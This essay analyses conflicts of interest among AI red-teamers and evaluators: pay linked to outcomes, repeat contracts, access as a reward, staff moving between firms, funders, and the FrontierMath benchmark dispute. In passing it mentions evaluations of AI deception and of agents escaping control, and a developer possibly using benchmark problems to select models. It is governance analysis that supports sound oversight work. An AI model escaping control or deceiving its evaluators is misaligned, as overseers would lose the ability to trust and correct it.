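Regulators do not always ban result-dependent pay. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices, has required companies to disclose it since the late 1990s, under a rule known as 21 CFR Part 54. The current text is in eCFR's *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (1998). The rule applies to the people who treat or evaluate patients in the main studies behind an application, and to their spouses and dependent children. The company that wants approval must disclose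 four kinds of interest, unless the investigator is its own employee, in which case it only has to identify them as one:

- **Compensation affected by the outcome**, meaning pay that could be higher if the study turns out well. This includes a larger fee for a good result, a royalty on sales, or payment in the company's shares. There is no minimum amount.
- **Equity in the company** worth more than \$50,000 if the shares are publicly traded, or of any value if they have no public price.
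- **A proprietary interest** in the product, such as a patent.
- **Other payments** of more than \$25,000 beyond the cost of the research, such as grants, equipment or consulting retainers.

If the same rule applied to red-teamers, a developer would have to disclose a fee conditional on a clean report. It would probably also have to disclose a release bonus, since the model is more likely to ship on time if the tests go well. It would not have to disclose a bounty under the first heading, because a bounty is higher when the result is bad for the company. That omission makes sense for the FDA, which is worried about studies that make a product look better than it is.

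Under the equity thresholds, a former Anthropic employee with \$40,000 in the company's shares, which now trade publicly, would be below the limit, but a former OpenAI employee with \$400 in OpenAI shares would not. The FDA adds a family's holdings together, according to University of Kentucky guidance, so a tester with \$30,000 in Anthropic shares would exceed the limit if her husband had another \$25,000. Equity and other payments count until a year after the study ends, so a developer could not avoid disclosure by giving the tester a \$30,000 retainer just after the report is submitted.

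None of these interests automatically disqualifies an investigator. The company must say what it has done to limit bias, and the FDA considers the size of the interest and the design of the study. The FDA may be satisfied if most of the other investigators have no such interest, if investigators do not know which patients received the drug, or if someone else measures the results. If it still has serious doubts, it can audit the data, ask for further analysis or another study, or refuse to rely on the study.

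Some of these protections would suit red-teaming. A developer could hire several testers and make sure most had no stake. Blinding is less promising, because it would remove a red-teamer's incentive only if she didn't know whose model she was attacking, and she can usually tell.

The larger difference is who receives the disclosure. A drug company has to send it to an agency that can reject the study. A red-teamer who declares her interests only to the developer is telling the party that benefits from a clean report and may have offered her the bonus. To serve the same purpose here, disclosure would have to reach whoever relies on the test in time for them to discount its results or ask for another test.

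## Repeat contracts, other business and future jobs

A red-teamer who owns no shares and earns a flat fee may still need the developer's goodwill. The developer decides whether to hire her again and whether she can test its next model before release. It may also offer her a job, buy other services from her firm, invest in the firm or buy it. None of this has to appear in her contract or her list of shareholdings, so a client that checked only those would consider her independent.

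### A firm with one large client

A red-teaming firm with revenue of \$5 million a year, 60% of it from one developer, would lose \$3 million in annual revenue if that client left. If the firm could save half of that by cutting staff and other costs, it would still lose \$1.5 million in profit over a year. A serious finding that made the client two percentage points more likely to leave would therefore cost the firm \$30,000 on average, compared with the \$25,000 lost by a tester with \$500,000 in shares in the earlier effort model.

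The table puts the firm into that model, with all the other figures unchanged.

| Share of revenue from the developer | Rise in the chance of losing it after a finding | Average loss | Hours worked | Chance that a flaw remains after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points | \$6,250 | 63 | 16% |
| 60% | 1 point | \$15,000 | 51 | 19% |
| 60% | 2 points | \$30,000 | 24 | 29% |
| 60% | 5 points | \$75,000 | 0 | 40% |

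The employee who attacks the model bears little of this loss herself, but her manager decides how many hours she gets and may edit her report.

A finding may make the client more likely to rehire the firm, since a developer's security staff hire red-teamers to find flaws and may drop a firm that never finds any. If a finding made the client two percentage points more likely to stay, the firm would work for 93 hours, compared with 69 for a tester with no stake. The client's reaction depends largely on who at the developer chooses the firm and when the finding arrives. An engineer may be grateful for a jailbreak reported in the first week, when she can still patch it, but her boss may be furious if the same jailbreak arrives two days before launch or appears in a public report. Repeat business may therefore affect the search for flaws less than it affects when the firm reports them and how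 it words its reports.

The experiments on auditors and agents are inconclusive. The future business in Moore and colleagues' study was worth at most \$10, and the Gujarat results cannot separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the other changes.

A developer could reduce the problem by hiring a firm to test its next three or four models, for a fixed fee owed regardless of what the firm finds. The firm would then have little reason to fear losing its next contract until it tested the last of those models. A limit on the share of revenue from any one client is harder to meet, because few companies build the most advanced models. If five developers bought equal amounts of testing from a firm that did no other work, each would still supply 20% of its revenue.

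### Access as a reward

An evaluator that charges nothing still needs access to the models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often commission outside assessments that no law requires, and that evaluators typically get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator without early access can test only the public version, whose safeguards may hide what the model can do, and its findings come too late to affect the launch. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship between evaluators and developers as a "lopsided power dynamic".

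The evaluator often wants more access while it is still writing its report. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit evaluator Transluce, describes a six-week assessment of OpenAI's alignment tests (tests for behaviour such as deception) that was due to start in early December 2026. The two organisations also intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not finalised the details. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after SecureBio finishes its current review. In both cases, the developer will decide on the next stage after seeing the results of the current one. These arrangements are sensible ways to build trust, and neither is evidence that an evaluator has softened a finding.

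Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the evaluators, argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations published by a group of evaluators, cannot address a developer's use of future access to influence an evaluator's current work. Publicity may help a little. Transluce plans to report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. If a developer refused access halfway through an assessment to punish a critical report, the refusal would then be public. The developer could still decline to start another assessment and blame a staff shortage.

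### Wackenhut and the mock attacks on reactors

The closest historical case comes from nuclear security. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has staged mock attacks on nuclear power plants since 1982. A team of attackers tries to reach and damage the equipment that protects the reactor or its spent fuel, and the plant's guards try to stop them. In 2004 the industry chose Wackenhut, a security company that guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, to supply the attackers. The fullest account is the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006).

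The earlier system was hardly independent either. From 1991 to 2001 the industry provided the attackers, and some were guards from the plant under test. The NRC suspended the exercises after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In trials at 14 plants, it found that the mock attackers did not always fight as well as a credible enemy would. To create its own team, it would have had to hire 40 people with special-operations or security training, which it could not do by its October 2004 deadline. In December 2003 the Commission decided to set standards for a shared team and let the industry select and train it.

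Nuclear plant owners had preferred a separate team for each company. They worried that a single permanent team would become more skilled than the attackers the NRC required plants to withstand. An AI developer could make a similar complaint about a red-teamer who has far more access than any real attacker.

As an alternative, the Department of Energy had offered in June 2003 to supply the attackers, probably from a Wackenhut subsidiary that guarded no nuclear power plants. The Inspector General concluded that the offer was viable and that NRC staff should have included it in the options they sent to the Commission. The chairman and two commissioners did not recall hearing about it. Accepting the offer would have reduced the conflict of interest but not removed it, because the subsidiary belonged to the same parent company.

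The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, received two bids and gave Wackenhut a three-year contract in June 2004. In July, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog, told the NRC's chairman in a letter that this was "a blatant conflict of interest", not just an apparent one. Public Citizen, a consumer group, counted Wackenhut guards at 31 of the 64 nuclear sites and argued that the attackers could easily hold back against them to help the company keep its guard contracts. An NRC director worried that Wackenhut might also attack its competitors' sites more aggressively than its own. CorpWatch's *US: Conflict of interest may hurt nuke security* also reports that Wackenhut guards had cheated before a mock attack at a government nuclear facility.

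Wackenhut's defenders had some good arguments. NRC staff expected the company's knowledge of plant designs to make its attackers "more worthy and knowledgeable". Wackenhut pointed out that any security firm with nuclear experience would probably have the same conflict. One commissioner thought the old system, in which plants used their own guards as attackers, deserved the criticism more. The NRC also kept control of the exercises by selecting the targets, approving the attack plans, sending contractors to follow the attackers and judging the results.

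In September 2004, after questions from the NRC, NEI made three commitments:

- The manager of the attackers would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, no longer to the head of the division that guarded the plants.
- The team would include guards from competitors' sites.
- No attacker would take part in an exercise at their home plant.

NEI could check the second and third commitments against the team's roster, and about a third of the attackers did come from other firms. It had to rely on the chief executive's word for the first. An NRC official visited the company's headquarters, examined its organisation chart and spoke to him. But both managers now answered to him, and his company stood to lose if the plants it guarded did badly.

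The Inspector General considered these steps reasonable but found that they could not guarantee complete separation, because nobody could be certain that the two parts of Wackenhut did not share plans for the exercises. The commitments were also voluntary, and the NRC had no authority to enforce them. The Inspector General's staff watched exercises at three plants, found no sign that the guards knew the plans in advance, and thought the NRC's monitoring looked sufficient to detect irregularities. The inquiry found no evidence that Wackenhut's attackers had held back, though watching so few exercises could hardly rule out that they sometimes did.

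The inquiry did find that the exercise schedule was handled carelessly. The NRC gave two of its contractors the dates of exercises for the next three years, although the inquiry saw no operational need for this. An employee of a plant operator, on loan to NEI, may have passed on information about an upcoming exercise at one of the operator's plants.

The NRC kept the arrangement despite the objections. Its fact sheet, archived in October 2012, still named Wackenhut as the team's manager and cited the "clear separation of functions", though the text may have been written several years earlier.

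The NRC controlled and graded the test itself, so it did not rely only on Wackenhut's good faith. In the Astra tests, OpenAI chose the red-teaming organisations, set their target and graded what they found. If one of them had also sold OpenAI safeguards, a promise of separate reporting lines within the firm would have given readers much less protection than the same promise gave at a nuclear plant.

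### Firms that sell something else to the developer

A red-teaming firm that also sells safeguards is in Wackenhut's position when it tests a model that its own product protects. It has a reason to find nothing, because a successful attack would reflect badly on the product. If the developer has not yet bought the product, the firm has a reason to find flaws, because a frightening result could lead to a sale. The simplest rule is to bar a firm from testing its own safeguards or selling a remedy for flaws it has just reported. Apollo Research, one of the evaluators now working inside OpenAI, advertises a product called Watcher on its website. Selling Watcher to OpenAI could create a conflict of interest, though merely having the product does not.

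Accenture has a larger documented tie to a developer it assesses. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic named the consulting firm its first embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator that works inside the company. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes adversarial testing. Anthropic pays for the work directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

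Accenture is so large that it probably doesn't depend on the evaluation fee, unlike a firm with one large client. The joint business may be the greater concern, because it could earn far more than the evaluation and presumably does better when companies trust Claude. Nothing published shows that this has affected Faculty's work. A client could avoid this concern by hiring a firm with no such partnership, but it might have to accept less experienced testers.

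Investors can also link a red-teaming firm to a developer. Even if the red-teamers own no shares in the developer, an investor in their firm might, and that investor could want them to find nothing. Suppose a fund owns \$10 million of the firm and \$1 billion of the developer. A finding that lowers the developer's value by 0.1% costs the fund \$1 million, a tenth of its stake in the red-teaming firm. The fund is unlikely to interfere in a single test, but it may help choose the firm's chief executive or decide whether to provide more money.

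The prospect of an acquisition would give the firm's owners more to lose. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another of its embedded evaluators, for more than \$5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. Its refusal suggests that it was not trying to please a buyer, but the owners of a firm that hoped for a sale might behave differently. If a developer would pay them \$1 billion more than anyone else, a finding that made the deal 0.1 percentage points less likely would cost them \$1 million on average.

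A developer that buys a red-teaming firm should then count the firm's work as internal testing, however independent the staff feel. The firm's other clients may also need to leave, because a competitor will own a firm that knows about weaknesses in their models. A contract could require a firm to disclose takeover talks as soon as they become serious, but the buyer will usually want to keep them secret.

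How much these ties matter depends on what the developer does with the results. OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. A close commercial relationship is unremarkable if Goodfire is helping OpenAI find bugs, but it becomes a problem if OpenAI cites the same work as independent evidence that its models are safe.

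### Moving between developers and evaluators

People with the skills to evaluate advanced AI models have often worked for the companies that build them. Barnes, METR's founder, is one example. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Miles Brundage, who previously led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams, heads AVERI, an institute launched in January 2026 that works on auditing AI developers. Former employees know where a developer's problems are likely to be, but they may be reluctant to criticise friends or systems they helped to build, or be too harsh if they left on bad terms.

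A future job at the developer can be worth more to a tester than a large shareholding. Suppose she earns \$250,000 a year and could earn \$850,000 at the developer, in line with the estimate quoted earlier for a mid-level engineer. If reporting a serious finding makes an offer five percentage points less likely, it costs her an average of \$30,000 in the first year's pay alone. In the effort model, this reduces her work from 69 hours to 24. But finding an impressive jailbreak may be her best way to get an offer, in which case the prospect of a job would make her work harder. It could still discourage her from publishing something that would embarrass her future colleagues.

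Cooling-off periods help both when a developer's employee becomes a tester and when a tester goes to work for the developer. A gap before testing gives a former employee time to sell her shares, and the model has probably changed since she worked on it. A gap after testing makes a job at the developer a more distant and less certain reward. If waiting a year halves the chance that the developer still wants the tester, the average loss in the example falls to \$15,000 and she works for 51 hours, so the wait weakens the incentive but does not remove it.

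The rule also has to cover pending job offers. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who, during an evaluation, receives a job offer from the developer at four times his salary, with as much equity as he had given up to become independent. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses pending offers, recent employment and past consulting. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "Conflict disclosures & cool off periods" among its protocols.

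A strict rule does more harm when few people can do the work. The former employee in the earlier example, who found flaws 50% faster than other testers, would work for about 60 hours if she had sold her shares and had no other bias. She would remain a better choice than the ordinary tester unless loyalty to her old colleagues cut that to about 46 hours. A long cooling-off period would exclude her whether or not she had that loyalty. NRC staff recognised the same shortage in the nuclear industry, where only a limited number of security firms had experience at nuclear plants.

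Safety can also improve when people move between red teams and the organizations they test. NRC staff liked the idea of a shared industry team because its members would return to their nuclear plants after two or three years and teach the guards how attackers think. A red-teamer who joins an AI developer may teach the same thing to the people who build its safeguards.

Narrower rules would keep more of these benefits. A former employee could test the developer's models, except for systems she had built, and work with a colleague who had never been employed there. A ban on job talks until some months after publication would sacrifice fewer of the benefits than a ban on ever joining the developer, and California has a rule on job-seeking. Both sides would need to follow the ban on job talks, since the developer can start the conversation too. Staff moves can also undo protections that seemed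 sound. Wackenhut's manager of attackers was responsible for keeping them separate from the guards, but moved to an operations position in the company in March 2006.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

Many of these ties now affect evaluators who work inside the developers' offices. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised similar "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that funding, access and reporting lines were still unsettled.

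Anthropic published its terms on 15 October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to own no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic would pay Accenture, but it was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. Paying Accenture does not strictly contradict the standard, since an evaluator can be paid without depending on the money, but a limit on fees and other business would make the standard clearer.

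METR has the most access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. The embedded team does not share its work with METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets and may stop the other projects from influencing the assessment, although both groups work for METR.

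Only evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, which includes SecureBio, need its approval to publish. Moving up a tier is therefore valuable to an evaluator, and Anthropic decides who moves up. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that regulators assign the bank examiners, while Anthropic chooses its own evaluators.

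OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. Their terms differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce and its staff accept no payment for their six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

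OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team before the pilot and can screen them for conflicts of interest. This screening is likely to catch a tester with ties to a rival developer. Readers of the report are more likely to worry about ties to OpenAI itself, but OpenAI has less reason to object to those, so someone else would need to check for them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves team members in many of these assessments and can choose which of its staff the assessors speak to.

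The published terms for Transluce mention no power to remove staff after OpenAI has approved them. Disagreements about access or redactions go first to a contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise concerns with the committee directly. This is better than leaving every dispute to the managers whose work Transluce is assessing. But the pilot lasts six weeks, and a developer that can decline to offer another does not need to dismiss anyone.

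OpenAI also has some control over what the assessors learn and publish. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complaining that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

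OpenAI's employees may also worry about the consequences of helping an evaluator. The company dismissed three of them in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, an embedded evaluator relies on employees to point out problems, and those employees also depend on the developer for their jobs.

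## Who funds evaluators, and their own conflict-of-interest policies

An evaluator that takes no money from developers has to depend on other funders. METR relies mainly on donations. Apollo Research asks developers to pay a fair market rate, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and charges nothing for other jobs. All three have voluntarily adopted and published conflict-of-interest rules that apply to evaluations in general, including red-teaming.

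| | METR | Apollo Research | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment from the developer | None for risk assessments, but free use of models | Fair market rate, as a general rule | Costs for some jobs, nothing for others |
| Pay that depends on the result | Does not arise | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| Other money | Takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees | Takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate | Allows no developer financial control over its work |
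| Conflicts that remain | Discloses them in its reports on companies | Keeps anyone with a financial interest off that evaluation | Discloses them, along with any funding |

The policies are less specific about shares than about fees. Apollo recuses anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in the organisation under evaluation, but its published norms do not specify who decides or how large the interest must be. On a strict reading, a pension invested in an index fund would count, and few staff would be eligible to take part. Neither METR's nor SecureBio's public summary gives a limit on staff shareholdings, though each refers readers to a fuller policy. METR's founder sold her OpenAI equity, but readers of a METR report would also want to know whether the people who did the testing hold shares. The SEC's rule for auditors bans direct holdings and exempts diversified funds, and any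 of these summaries could include the same rule in one sentence.

SecureBio's disclosure promise is the most useful of the three because it covers every public report, including those on work for which SecureBio received nothing. But it does not promise to state the amount, so a reader may be unable to tell a \$5,000 payment from a \$500,000 one. METR promises to disclose conflicts it has not been able to mitigate, but it decides which those are. Apollo's general practice is to charge the developer, so readers of its reports can assume the developer paid, but its norms include no promise to publish the fee. Any of the three could state the fee and the developer's share of its annual income in two lines.

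### Unpaid work and its donors

METR's *Why donate?* argues that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy and lets it choose the research it finds most promising. The first claim fits the earlier example of a firm with one large client, since an evaluator that charges nothing has no revenue to lose when a client leaves. The money has also been easier to find than one might expect. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about \$71 million in commitments in six months.

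METR uses a lot of free tokens, the small pieces of text that developers count to measure use of their models. It names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have supplied them. An evaluator hardly benefits from free tokens when it uses them to test the supplier's model. But METR also uses free tokens for research and engineering, and those are closer to a donation, because it would otherwise have to buy them. OpenAI treats such credit as a form of compensation.

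Suppose an evaluator would have to spend \$1 million a year to replace the free tokens it uses for its own research. If a serious finding made the developer two percentage points more likely to cut off the supply, the finding would cost the evaluator \$20,000 on average. In the earlier effort model, the evaluator would then search for 44 hours instead of 69. The loss would be smaller if another developer made up the shortfall, which is plausible for METR since it has several suppliers. An evaluator with METR's income could probably afford to buy the tokens for its general research and accept free ones only for tests. Otherwise it could at least publish the value of the free tokens it receives.

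Unpaid evaluators still need the developer's cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part voluntarily in METR's pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside those companies could escape control. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, although it stands by its conclusions. One reader replied that the most important part might be a footnote. By this reader's account of it, companies could leave silently at any time, and METR had set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions and held back unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships. METR deserves credit for disclosing these limits. But a customer or regulator might have wanted exactly that comparison between the companies, and a larger endowment would not have made it easier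 to publish.

An evaluator can depend as heavily on one donor as on one customer. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the larger donations to Epoch, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks. Since June 2022, Epoch has received about \$48 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, which is roughly 96% of the listed donations with a stated amount. Epoch also earns money from contracts, but it would presumably have to shrink drastically if that donor left. METR's list of supporters is more varied and includes several foundations, wealthy individuals, The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED) and the UK's AI Security Institute, but it gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell how much METR depends on its largest supporter.

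It is harder to predict which way a donor would push an evaluator than which way a developer would. Many people who fund AI evaluators are presumably worried about AI, and they may lose interest in an organisation that keeps reporting that models are safe. A donor who owns shares in a developer might prefer reassuring results. An evaluator could address conflicts from shareholdings by asking its largest donors about their investments, just as it asks its staff. Donors' worries about AI are harder to address, because they are also a good reason to pay for testing.

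### Paid work and its customers

Apollo argues for charging because it thinks evaluation should grow into an established industry in which customers pay evaluators fairly. It leaves room for other arrangements once the field is more mature. Paying properly has some merit, since the Gujarat auditors' original fees did not cover the cost of a proper audit. Paid work can also grow with demand. If a test costs \$200,000 and developers release ten more models a year, an unpaid evaluator needs another \$2 million from donors, whereas a paid one can bill the developers for the extra tests.

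Unpaid work also means that charities subsidise some of the world's most valuable companies. Epoch AI tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants to avoid accidentally subsidising its partners, and it puts any profit into its own research. A commercial red-teaming firm might also object that it cannot compete with a free service, although this may not be much of a problem yet because developers have plenty of models to test.

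The drawback is that the evaluator depends on its customer. Apollo's ban on grants and investments outside its contracts addresses one form of this dependence. Without the ban, a developer could pay a modest, fixed fee for an evaluation and follow a favorable report with a \$1 million research grant. In practice, the evaluator's pay would then depend on the result, even though the contract fee was fixed. But the ban does not limit how much ordinary evaluation work Apollo may do for one developer, and under its general policy more work means more revenue.

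SecureBio asks developers only to cover its costs, which removes the profit from a job but not all of the financial dependence. If a non-profit spends \$2 million a year on salaries and developers reimburse half of it, losing all of those developers would force it to find \$1 million or dismiss half its staff. Reimbursement protects independence best when the evaluator can do without it, for example because it uses temporary staff for the paid jobs or has donors who would replace the money.

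FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, caps revenue from for-profit AI developers, including charities acting on their behalf, at 10% of its total revenue, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*. It has also turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. In the earlier example, the firm with one large client would search for 64 hours instead of 24 if 10% of its revenue were at risk instead of 60%.

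However, the cap means that FAR.AI must raise nine dollars elsewhere for every dollar it earns from developers, so its paid testing cannot grow much faster than its donations and other income. A research organisation that tests models as a secondary activity can manage under this rule, but a firm that only red-teamed AI models could not, since almost all of its likely customers are developers. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works with AI companies on public participation, goes further and currently accepts only charitable donations.

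### Donations from developers' employees

METR refuses donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. The words "at the direction of" cover gifts that an employee asks a fund or foundation to make, which is how wealthy people often give. Employees who own shares in their company have a financial interest in clean reports, even if they donate with good intentions. Their donations can also lead the company to contribute if it matches gifts, as Anthropic reportedly does for some early employees.

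The rule is probably expensive, because Anthropic's listing has made many of its employees rich and let them sell some of their shares, and people who work on advanced AI are more likely than most to see the value of testing it. The rule also has gaps, since METR's wording for donors does not mention a developer's investors or its former employees, who may own just as many shares as current ones.

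AVERI, the institute that works on auditing AI developers, made the opposite choice and accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though not from executives. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that these donations were part of the \$7.5 million AVERI had raised toward the \$13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, said these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability. On this view, employees who give to AVERI are acting against their employers' narrow financial interests, and refusing their money would turn away some of the best-informed supporters of stricter testing.

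Both rules can be reasonable because the two organisations do different work. METR assesses particular developers, so a gift from one developer's staff could cast doubt on a particular report. Brundage calls AVERI a think tank and expects other organisations to sell audits. AVERI's donors can't easily buy a favourable report, but they could influence what it recommends. For example, a donor who works for a developer might favour audit rules that their company can easily meet. If AVERI begins assessing developers itself, METR's rule would suit it better.

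AVERI's other donors, including the insurance start-up AI Underwriting Company, have interests of their own. Brundage expects insurers to push developers toward outside audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, and a company that insures AI risks could gain from rules that made audits common. Such a company probably has more reason to want strict audits than lenient ones, but it still has a financial interest in the recommendations of a body it helps to fund. Disclosure seems enough to address this conflict.

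### The FrontierMath case

The best-known dispute over an evaluator's funding concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of new, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. AI companies were not supposed to have seen the problems. Fortune (2025) reports that earlier models such as GPT-4 solved less than 2% of them, and that OpenAI's o3 model solved slightly more than 25% in a demonstration. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had most of the problems and solutions. Epoch first thanked OpenAI for its support on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3, in a new version of its paper that did not mention OpenAI's access.

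A contractor for Epoch drew attention to the arrangement in January 2025 in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch had asked the mathematicians who wrote the problems to sign confidentiality agreements and not to discuss the problems even by email, but many did not know that OpenAI was involved. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing its funder or OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3, and admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

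In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledged that its contract had always allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, as long as it did not name the company. It had told only some of them. Several commenters on the LessWrong post minded this more than the funding itself, because some mathematicians might have refused to write problems for OpenAI if they had known.

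OpenAI's access also made the o3 score harder to trust. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and Besiroglu described only a verbal agreement that it would not train models on them. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI could have benefited without training on the problems, by testing several versions of a model on them and continuing with the best one. OpenAI denied that FrontierMath had guided the development of o3, and it had little time to use the problems that way, since Epoch had begun creating them only that autumn. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately. But he wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on a separate set of problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

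That separate set was not finished when the dispute began. It was to contain 50 problems, and OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer also objected to this arrangement, because OpenAI would still own the problems and could read them before its models took the test. A specialist typically needs several hours to solve a FrontierMath problem, and sometimes days. At a day each, all 50 would take 50 days of expert work, which would cost OpenAI very little. Nobody has shown that OpenAI did this, but readers had to trust it not to.

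SecureBio keeps a set of test tasks that it shares with no outside organisation, and checks whether models do suspiciously better on the others. It also reports only summary statistics, so that a developer can't work out which tasks its model failed. A developer that runs the model on its own computers may still be able to read the questions as they arrive. MINT Research describes a 2026 pilot that addressed this problem, in which three Google DeepMind researchers reported that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

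After the dispute, Epoch promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. In line with that promise, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current page for the hardest problems, includes a notice that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch's list of funders also names its paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others, although it may leave out contracts under \$30,000. When choosing partners, Epoch also considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

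Epoch continued to work for OpenAI. Its list for 2026 includes an audit of FrontierMath's data with the company. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 of the problems and removed 12. If the audit contributed to these changes, OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, because removing a problem that its model gets wrong raises the model's score. OpenAI may well have reported only real errors, and a benchmark with mistakes in 42% of its problems clearly needed correcting. Readers can now at least see that OpenAI was involved.

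Epoch also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these investments will do well in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for an organisation that studies trends, but an evaluator that wants a similar hedge would do better to hold a broad fund than shares in a developer it assesses.

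A red-teaming firm that signs a contract keeping its payment secret needs the developer's permission to disclose that payment. SecureBio can therefore keep its promise to disclose funding in every public report only if it refuses such a clause before starting the job.

### Governments and insurers as payers

Developers usually choose their own evaluators, whether those evaluators charge a fee, recover their costs or work for free. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard terms that would prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also calls for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

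A government could pay evaluators instead. METR already earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, but this covers advice on methods for assessing loss of control, not tests of a particular developer's model. A government that commissioned such tests would have no direct stake in the model's launch date, and it could offer an evaluator several years of work. But it might want its country's AI companies to succeed, or it might cut the budget after an election. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for auditors who are free from political as well as commercial influence, and expresses doubt that governments should be the only source of expertise. Government work can also be less open. Epoch, for example, prefers projects with public results but makes exceptions when it advises governments on sensitive topics.

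An insurer has a more direct reason to want a thorough test, because it pays for the damage if the tester misses something. Brundage suggests that insurers could require independent evaluations before they cover a company. This would help most with harms that an insurer can price, such as a faulty agent deleting a customer's records, and much less with a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer before it paid for all the damage. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) also points out that insurance would give developers the right incentives only if the law made them liable for the harm.

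### A pooled fund and assigned testers

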